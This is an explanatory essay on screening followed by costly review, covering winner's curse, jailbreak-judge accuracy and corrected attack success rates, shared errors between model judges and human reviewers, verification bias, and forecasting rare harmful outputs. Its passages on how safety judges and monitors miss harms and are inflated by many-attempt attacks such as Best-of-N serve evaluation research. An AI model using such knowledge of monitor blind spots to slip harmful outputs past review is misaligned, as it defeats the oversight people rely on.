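*WingBench* compared three versions of one evolutionary search. Each version ran ten searches per task with 32 tests per search, for a total of 320 tests per task. The first version completed its search on the surrogate, then tested the 32 wings with the best predictions. The second also completed its search first, but used each test result to choose which of 64 saved wings to test next. The third alternated between searching and testing. After every test, it updated its estimates of each wing's chance of failure and of the surrogate's error, and used both when creating new wings.

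| Use of test results | Scores at low load | Scores at nominal load | Scores at high load | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83 | 118 | 201 of 960 (21%) |
| To choose among saved wings | 0 | 85 | 112 | 197 of 960 (21%) |
| To create new wings | 14 | 246 | 247 | 507 of 960 (53%) |

Test results helped only when they changed which wings the search created. Choosing more carefully among the saved wings made no difference, probably because those wings shared the same problems. The versions also differed in when they made their surrogate predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. A different evolutionary method that used feedback to create new wings got scores from 492 of its 960 tests, including 93 at low load.

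A second screen that predicts failures may be unreliable on designs optimised against the first. *WingBench* trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 earlier designs and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random failing design as riskier than a random working one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On held-out designs from the same data, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71. On the 3,840 designs that the surrogate-assisted searches tested, they scored 0.41 to 0.52 at low load and 0.51 to 0.75 at the other loads.

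The drop was severe on one task and uneven on the others. Search pressure may not be the only cause, because the classifiers were trained to predict failures under the earlier data's flight conditions, which differ from the benchmark's. But they also got worse within the earlier data, scoring only 0.52 to 0.63 when they trained on the most typical 85% of designs and predicted the most extreme 15%.

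The tests that returned a score were highly repeatable. When separate runs tested the same wing on the same task, they agreed on whether it got a score in 800 of 809 cases. One test repeated on a rebuilt system gave exactly the same score, 33.4018. Picking the wing with the best tested score could therefore reintroduce little of the winner's curse, and the overestimation stayed in the surrogate's predictions. However, repeatability does not show that the simulation matches a real wing.

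The averages of the tested scores can still mislead because they leave out the failures. At nominal load, the search that ignored test results recommended wings that averaged 33.22, slightly better than the 33.04 from the search that used test results to create new wings. But only four of the first search's ten recommended wings got a score, while all ten of the second's did. At high load, the first search averaged 32.12 from five scored wings, and the second averaged 31.64 from ten.

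The proof that costly scores are unbiased requires the average to include every survivor, so it does not apply when a test fails to produce a valid score. Counting these failures as zeros would also be wrong, since some of the wings may be good. With a different mesh setting, the program could mesh 605 of 1,913 wings that had failed at that stage. *WingBench* therefore reports both the average and the share of recommended wings that have a valid score.

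### When the judge's verdict is the result

In much AI safety research, the screen's output is the published result. Researchers attack a language model and report the attack success rate according to a judge, with no costly evaluation to correct the judge's errors.

Some judges do well on ordinary outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 outputs from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. A dedicated safety classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful outputs (its *recall*), and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful (its *precision*). Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 81% to 94%, but recalls of 6% to 65%.

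*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges on outputs from attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and contractors labelled another 4,272, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An output labelled 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if its instructions would not have worked. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

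The labellers judged 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, which gives StrongREJECT a precision of 22% on this set. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.

This 22% is not directly comparable with Gao's 83.5%, because the judges are different and precision depends on how common harmful outputs are. The classifier in the earlier example with 10,000 outputs has a precision of 14% when 1% of the outputs are harmful, but would have a precision of 80% if 20% were. An attack that rarely succeeds will therefore lower a judge's precision even if its outputs are no harder to judge than others.

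To remove this effect, the researchers built a set of 2,746 labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and tested four other judges on it. HarmBench's classifier was right about only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs for unmodified harmful requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, depending on the attack. Its AUC was lowest for an attack that uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts. Changing the threshold for flagging an output cannot make a judge with an AUC near 0.5 reliable.

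These results make the judges look less accurate than they are on attacked outputs as a whole. StrongREJECT had already flagged every labelled output as harmful, so the sample excluded most of the obvious refusals but kept the harmless outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. If 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are refusals and a judge classifies all of them correctly, along with about 55% of the remaining 1,000, its overall accuracy is about 95.5%. But the attack success rate depends on the flagged outputs, so errors among them still matter a great deal.

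Attacks that draw many outputs give the judge more chances to make a mistake, even if nobody intends to mislead it. An attack usually counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its outputs. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, an attack that draws 10,000 independent harmless outputs has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

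There is weaker evidence that attacks mislead judges more as the attacks progress. Neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently during the attacks. But the labelled outputs had all been flagged, so they probably included few refusals even at the start, which would hide any progress in overcoming refusals.

The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

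### Assumptions behind the corrected rates

The correction assumes that the judge never misses a harmful output. Suppose an attack produces one output per request. Let q be the share of outputs that the judge flags, p its precision, and m the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. The true success rate is then

qp + (1 − q)m,

and the correction keeps only qp. The researchers expected nearly all unflagged outputs to be harmless, which is plausible because most attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer. But nobody labelled these outputs, so the study cannot show that m is small.

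Missed outputs would lower every corrected rate without changing the ranking if the judge missed the same proportion of harmful outputs for each attack. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Minor changes to outputs that left them just as harmful raised a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful outputs it misses, by as much as 0.24. A difference of that size between two attacks can reverse their order:

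| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 40% | 25% |
| Precision | 60% | 80% |
| Corrected rate | 24% | 20% |
| Recall | 90% | 66% |
| True success rate | 27% | 30% |

The correction also multiplies a rate measured per request by a precision measured per output. If the judge flags three outputs for one request, and each independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 66%. Multiplying by the precision gives only 30%, which would be right if the judge were either correct about all three or wrong about all three. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also calculates the chance of at least one harmful output, and recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. The simple correction may underestimate success most for attacks that produce many flagged outputs. Best-of-N's fall from first to last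 therefore shows that its high ranking depended on false alarms, but is weaker evidence that it was the least effective attack.

Requests with many flagged outputs can also have too much influence on the precision. Suppose the judge flags 90 outputs for one request, of which 9 are harmful, and 10 for another, of which 9 are harmful. The precision over all 100 outputs is 18%, but the average of the two requests' precisions is 50%. The success rate counts each request once, so the 18% gives the first request too much weight. In the labelled data, some requests produced many more flagged outputs than others.

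A precision measured on one set of outputs may be wrong for another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that existing corrections can become biased when the outputs used to measure a judge's errors differ from the outputs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines comparisons that use the same judge error rates for every model. If the judge's error rates actually differ between models, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model and still appear highly certain.

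## What if the costly evaluation shares the screen's errors?

If the costly evaluation tends to make the same mistakes as the screen, its scores for the candidates that pass the screen are too high on average. The screen overrated many of these candidates, and the costly evaluation will tend to overrate them too. The proof that a separate evaluation removes the winner's curse requires the two sets of errors to be unrelated. If they are correlated, part of the curse remains, and its size depends on how strong the correlation is.

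### The size of the bias

As before, the screen's score is S = θ + a and the costly score is Y = θ + b. Let τ, σa and σb be the standard deviations of the true value θ and the errors a and b, and let ρ be the correlation between a and b. Suppose θ, a and b are normally distributed and neither error is related to θ.

- The error b is related to S only through a, so the covariance of b and S is ρσaσb.
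- For a candidate whose screen score lies d above the pool's mean, b therefore averages d × ρσaσb / (τ² + σa²).
- If the survivors' screen scores average i standard deviations above the mean, their average d is i × √(τ² + σa²).

Putting the last two together, the survivors' costly scores are too high on average by

ρ × σa × σb × i / √(τ² + σa²).

In the earlier normal example, τ and σa are 1, σb is 0.5, and i is 2.063 for the top 5%. With ρ = 0.5, the bias is about 0.36, so survivors with a true mean of 1.46 average 1.82 on the costly evaluation.

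| Share surviving | Mean true value | Mean costly score (ρ = 0.5) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.36 | 0.47 |

With independent errors the cut-off made no difference to the bias. With correlated errors, a stricter screen makes it worse.

The costly score is overstated by a fraction ρσb/σa of the screen's overstatement, which in this example is a quarter. A precise evaluation is therefore biased less than a crude one with the same correlation, because its errors are smaller. Averaging 100 reviewers of the same kind would cancel most of the errors that differ between them, but the error they all share with the screen would remain, and so would the bias of 0.36. Retesting the best survivor has the same limitation.

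### Human reviewers with a blind spot

The earlier example with 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose they catch 95% of the harmful outputs they read and wrongly label 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. The screen still sends them 80 harmful and 495 harmless outputs.

| Plan | Harmful outputs condemned | Harmless outputs condemned | "Harmful" verdicts that are right |
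|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Screen first, independent errors | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Screen first, shared blind spot | 76 | 99 | 43% |

If the reviewers read every output, two-thirds of their "harmful" verdicts are wrong, because harmful outputs are so rare. A screen whose errors are independent of theirs removes most of the harmless outputs they would have misjudged. In the last row, the reviewers wrongly label 20% of the harmless outputs that the screen flagged as harmful, perhaps because both treat any mention of a dangerous chemical as harmful. These shared errors eliminate about four-fifths of the gain in accuracy. They also inflate the reported rate of harm among flagged outputs. The true rate is 13.9%, and the reviewers would report 15% with independent errors and 30% with shared ones.

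An ordinary accuracy test could miss these shared errors. If reviewers wrongly judge 20% of the 495 flagged harmless outputs and about 1% of the other 9,405 to be harmful, their error rate across all harmless outputs is still only 2%. A test on randomly chosen outputs would therefore show the same error rate as for the reviewers whose errors are independent of the screen's. The correlation between the screen's false alarms and the reviewers' is only about 0.3 in this case.

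### Model judges make the same mistakes

A developer might use one language model as the screen and another as the costly evaluation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent language models are when they act as judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39.

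A standard formula converts the judges' average error correlation, r, into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

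*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) builds on this result with a much larger panel. On three language tasks, 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. It took 2.3 to 3.75 human labels per item to estimate the full spread of human opinion as accurately as the panel did. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a task closer to a safety review, the 32 judges were worth 1.7 votes, or 1.5 human labels per item.

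The most capable judges may be the least independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the three together worth only 1.37 independent judges. On RewardBench, a more general test, the same judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

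Choosing a second judge from another company is a weak safeguard. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. They don't identify the cause, but training three small models to judge preferences slightly lowered their correlation, so this kind of training alone does not explain why judges correlate.

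### Shared rubrics and training labels

People can share a model's errors too, if both follow the same instructions. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 outputs using guidelines that mirrored the model's prompt. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and GPT-4o was 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators for *IndicSafeEval* (2026) also used the same safety policy and scoring guidelines as the automated judge. Kappa for safe and unsafe verdicts was 0.81 to 0.84, which *IndicSafeEval* cites as support for replacing human annotation with the judge.

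Such agreement is good evidence that the model applies the rubric as people would, but it can't reveal mistakes in the rubric. If the rubric counts every answer with a warning label as safe, the model and the annotators will pass the same dangerous answers and agree perfectly.

Training labels can have the same effect. A classifier trained on the reviewers' past verdicts also learns their habitual mistakes, and the same reviewers will then confirm its errors. Similarly, engineers train a surrogate model on results from the full simulation. If the simulation understates the drag of certain wings, so will the surrogate. The search will favour those wings, and the simulation will confirm the surrogate's low drag estimates. Only a different kind of measurement, such as a wind-tunnel test, could show the error.

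### Reviewers who see the screen's verdict

Telling the reviewer what the screen concluded is the most direct way to pass on its errors. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote. When annotators worked without suggestions, only 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of the five. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented the labels.

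The experimenters then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, so some annotators may have accepted a reasonable alternative rather than an error. But a developer who validated the model against the assisted labels would have greatly overestimated its agreement with independent human judgement.

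Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

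Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those they had to understand the task's rules to spot. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI did better. Every group was shown the suggested figures, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because of anchoring.

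The experiment also varied how much work it took to correct the AI. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer figures. Reviewers could likewise overrule the screen less often if the review form requires a written reason only when they overrule it.

### Blind review

The obvious remedy is to hide the screen's result. The largest body of evidence comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding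 the decision made almost no difference.

When the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. Blinding may not fully explain this difference, because the centres chose their own procedures, and first readers, whom blinding could not affect, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. The difference is also much smaller than in the experiments with AI suggestions, though these readers were trained specialists and saw a colleague's decision rather than an AI's.

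Some AI researchers already blind their reviewers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 randomly selected outputs for harmfulness without seeing the model judge's scores. This kept the scores from influencing their ratings, but they used the judge's definitions of harm, so any errors in those definitions could still affect both sets of ratings.

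Hiding everything also discards useful information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. They focused on 280 sentences for which the AI checker had low confidence. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% correct against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

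In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output reduced it. A reviewer could instead record a verdict before seeing the screen's reasons. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

### A different kind of evaluator

People are a more independent check on a model than another model is, but far from a fully independent one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, from datasets on which models often make mistakes. The errors of human panels and models correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Correlations between verdicts scored as right or wrong are only a rough substitute for ρ, but using these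 values as ρ in the normal example would give biases of 0.30 and 0.44.

This advantage shrinks if people see the model's answers. Unaided panels were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of them, although overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5% unaided, 61.7% assisted). The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop. It still shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches the screen's errors.

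A weaker model can also be a useful second judge. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%), though it was more accurate on the safety data (71.3% against 68.0%).

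Li and colleagues improved their panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same items, so the winner's curse may account for part of the improvement.

### Harmless outputs in the queue

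Even a blinded reviewer usually knows that the screen flagged everything in the queue. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much the mix of cases can matter. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without knowing that proportion. They recalled 33% of the healthy women, while other radiologists had recalled 2% of the same women in the original screening, where cancer was rare. The share of cancers detected also rose, from 61% to 81%. The original readers had more information about each woman, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole difference.

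In the example with 10,000 outputs, the screen raises the share of harmful outputs from 1% to 13.9%. Adding harmless outputs to the queue would bring the share closer to 1%, but reducing it to just 5% would take 1,025 extra outputs, nearly tripling the reading.

A smaller number of outputs already known to be harmless can at least show how often reviewers raise false alarms, as long as the screen flagged those outputs. Out of 200 of them, reviewers who share the screen's blind spot would judge about 40 harmful, and independent reviewers about four. Out of 200 harmless outputs that the screen did not flag, the reviewers with the blind spot would judge only about two harmful, so they would appear accurate.

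Forensic scientists have proposed a similar method for fingerprints, in which the examiner compares a crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several "fillers" known not to match. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested it on 347 students. With three fillers, false matches to innocent suspects fell from 35.7% to 13.2%, but correct matches to guilty suspects also fell, from 67.7% to 38.5%. The students became more overconfident, even though they learned at once when they had picked a filler. Examiners using this method can pick only one print from the set, whereas reviewers judge each output separately, so the loss of correct matches may not occur in a review queue.

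## What do screened results say about the outputs nobody reviewed?

Reviewing the outputs selected by the screen gives no direct information about the rest, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the rate of harm across all of a model's outputs has to assume something about the ones nobody read. The estimate will be far too high if the evaluator assumes that the unread outputs are like the reviewed ones, and too low if the evaluator assumes that they are harmless.

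### Two rates from one review

In the example with 10,000 outputs, reviewers who never make a mistake read the 575 outputs the screen kept and find 80 harmful ones. That is 13.9% of the reviewed outputs and 0.8% of all outputs. The true rate is 1%, because the screen dropped another 20 harmful outputs. Reporting 13.9% as the model's general rate of harm would overstate it almost fourteenfold, and treating the 80 confirmed cases as a complete count would leave out a fifth of the harmful outputs.

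Both mistakes come from applying a correct percentage to the wrong group of outputs, so retesting the outputs that passed screening or shrinking their scores would not help. Neither mistake is a winner's curse, because these reviewers make no errors.

Both rates also depend on the screen. The confirmed share of all outputs is the true rate multiplied by the screen's recall. Dividing that share by the fraction of outputs flagged gives the rate among reviewed outputs. The table shows the same 10,000 outputs at three thresholds.

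| Screen | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Rate among reviewed | Confirmed share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% | 0.95% |
| Original | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% |

If a developer moved from the original threshold to the strict one between two releases, the rate among reviewed outputs would more than triple and the confirmed share would fall by over a third, even if the model had not changed. Keeping the screen fixed only partly solves this problem, because it may catch a different share of a new model's harmful outputs.

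### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients with an abnormal scan or blood test. If researchers then estimate the scan's accuracy using only the patients who had a biopsy, their estimate is distorted. This is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

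Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, 55 had the disease and the scan had detected 50 of them, a *sensitivity* (the medical name for recall) of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the calculation leaves out most of the sick patients whom the scan missed.

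The correction applies the disease rate found by biopsy in each group to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, which suggests 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found disease, which suggests 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom the scan correctly clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

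The correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. It would fail if, among patients with normal scans, doctors sent the sicker-looking ones for a biopsy.

Real studies show large corrections too. In *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction* (1996), Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues examined the records of 2,688 patients who had had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 went on to angiography, the definitive test. Among those 471, the scan's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 14%. After correction, the figures were 82% and 59%. The corrected figures imply that roughly 140 of the 1,265 patients with normal scans had the disease.

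The correction can be very unstable when researchers find few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cases instead of five among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. One case would give 87%, and none would give 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because the definitive examination found no disease in the test-negative women who had it. One case among those women would have reduced the figure to 70%.

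*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate screening study that had almost no information about men who tested negative. Each of 403 men had three screening tests, and 221 tested negative on all three. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, which he was given because a computer program had detected a lesion on his scan. The standard correction applies the disease rate among the biopsied men in this group to the other 220, but with one biopsy that rate can only be 0% or 100%. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who test negative.

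### Recall that looks perfect

In AI evaluations, reviewers often check none of the outputs that the screen discarded. If a developer calculates the screen's accuracy in the running example from the 575 reviewed outputs alone, every harmful output in the calculation is one the screen flagged, so the calculated recall is 80 out of 80.

| Measure | From all 10,000 outputs | From the 575 reviewed outputs |
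|---|---|---|
| Precision | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95% | 0% |

A screen that caught only ten of the 100 harmful outputs would also have a recall of 100% by this method. Begg and Greenes's correction can't fix this figure, because it requires the rate of harm among reviewed discards, and no discards were reviewed. Reviewing a random sample of the discards would provide an estimate of that rate.

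Precision is correct in both columns because it concerns only flagged outputs. For the same reason, it is the easiest measure to check but a poor guide to what the screen misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem in economics, where a language model labelled job postings as remote or not remote. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found the label almost always right. But removing the false positives hardly changed the estimated effect of remote work on pay, and the real concern was the remote postings that the model had missed.

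A sound recall figure includes an estimate of the missed cases and is often imprecise. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults in AI compilers, estimates that its initial filter dropped about 45 relevant records, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111, which implies a recall of 70% to 95%.

Selection can also distort comparisons between screens. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.83 on randomly chosen cases. Its AUC fell to 0.72 when he tested it only on the half of the cases it had ranked highest, and rose to 0.94 when an equally accurate classifier with unrelated scores selected the half. A developer who compares an old screen with a proposed replacement using only outputs the old one selected could therefore see a large advantage for the new screen when the two are equally good. This advantage is not guaranteed, because in another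 simulation, where the two classifiers' scores were correlated, selection by the other classifier lowered the AUC to 0.68.

### Defects in an ordering agent

People rarely review every output, but when they do, they can find many defects that automated screening missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to stop faulty versions of the agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while people who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found.

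A developer who sent only flagged conversations to reviewers would have had nothing to review in the batch of 100, and might have reported a defect rate of zero. Statistical corrections for a screen's known error rates cannot help here, because this screen would flag nothing whether defects were common or absent.

The result is weaker evidence against model judges in general. The agent's model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scoring categories were also too narrow. They covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, while half of the 30 recurring problems concerned other things, such as keeping track of the cart. The judge scored 113 of the 114 notes about the cart or order confirmation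 under tone of voice.

### When people choose which discards to read

Reading some of the discards does not solve the problem if someone picks the ones that look suspicious. Suppose users complain about 60 of the 9,425 discards in the running example, and the developer reviews all 60 and finds that 15 are harmful. The harm rate among reviewed discards is then 25%, compared with 13.9% among the outputs the classifier flagged.

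Begg and Greenes's correction would apply this 25% to every discarded output and estimate that 2,356 are harmful, when only 20 are. It would put the screen's recall at 3%, when it is actually 80%. A new classifier trained on the reviewed outputs might learn that a low score from the old screen is a sign of harm. This pattern holds only among the reviewed outputs, where low-scoring outputs appear only if a user complained.

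In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found evidence of such a reversal in heart medicine. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Some heart disease does not show up on an ECG, and doctors send patients with normal-looking ECGs for testing when their symptoms or blood tests are worrying. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease.

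The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested ones, which is worse than guessing. Untested patients had no definitive diagnosis, so the researchers used serious heart problems within 30 days as the outcome instead. This change could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.31.

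### The worst case

Safety evaluators often care more about the most harmful output than about the average one. The worst output that passes the screen is one of the 10,000, so it can't be more harmful than the worst of the 10,000. If the screen drops the worst output, the evaluator underestimates the worst case. The evaluator can't overestimate it as long as the reviewers judge severity correctly, so screening biases the estimate downward on average.

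The size of this bias depends on which harmful outputs the screen misses. If the screen in the running example is equally likely to catch every harmful output, it has an 80% chance of sending the worst one to the reviewers, and when it misses that one, it will usually send them the second or third worst. But suppose that ten of the 100 harmful outputs involve an unfamiliar and much more severe kind of harm, and that the screen catches 79 of the 90 familiar outputs and on average one of the ten unfamiliar ones. Its overall recall is still 80%, and the reviewers still find 80 harmful outputs among 575. But the screen now misses the worst output nine times in ten and has a 35% chance of missing all ten unfamiliar ones.

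This pattern is plausible because developers build screens from examples and categories of harm they already know. In one problem that Zhang and colleagues documented, a customer with dairy products already in the cart mentions a dairy allergy, then confirms the order. The judge had no category for allergies and filed such conversations under tone of voice.

### The same budget spent at random

Evaluators who use a screen can reply that they could never have read all 10,000 outputs. If they had read 575 at random, they would have found only about six harmful ones and had a 5.75% chance of including the worst output. In the earlier example with normal distributions, testing the screen's top 50 candidates also found a much better candidate than testing 50 at random.

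This reply is right for most kinds of harm, but not for those the screen hardly ever catches. Screening finds more cases of a given kind than random review does if the screen's recall for that kind is higher than the share of all outputs that people review, which is 5.75% here. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of ten harmful outputs of the same kind by reading 575 outputs, assuming the screen catches each of the ten independently.

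| Screen's recall for this kind of harm | Screened review | Random review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 45% |
| 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 0% | 0% | 45% |

Screening with even 10% recall is better than reviewing outputs at random. Random review is better only when the screen misses all or nearly all cases of some kind of harm. An evaluator cannot tell from the outputs that survive the screen whether it has such a gap, which is a reason to spend part of the budget on a random audit.

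### Harm that appears only after release

The worst of the 10,000 outputs is also a poor estimate of the worst a model will produce for millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all queries in a deployment.

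The method relies on a pattern among the most dangerous queries, those with the highest elicitation probabilities. A query with elicitation probability p has the score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it beyond them.

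Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as queries become ten times rarer. If the same pattern holds for rarer queries, it falls to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the most dangerous one would produce the harmful behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though no query in a test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

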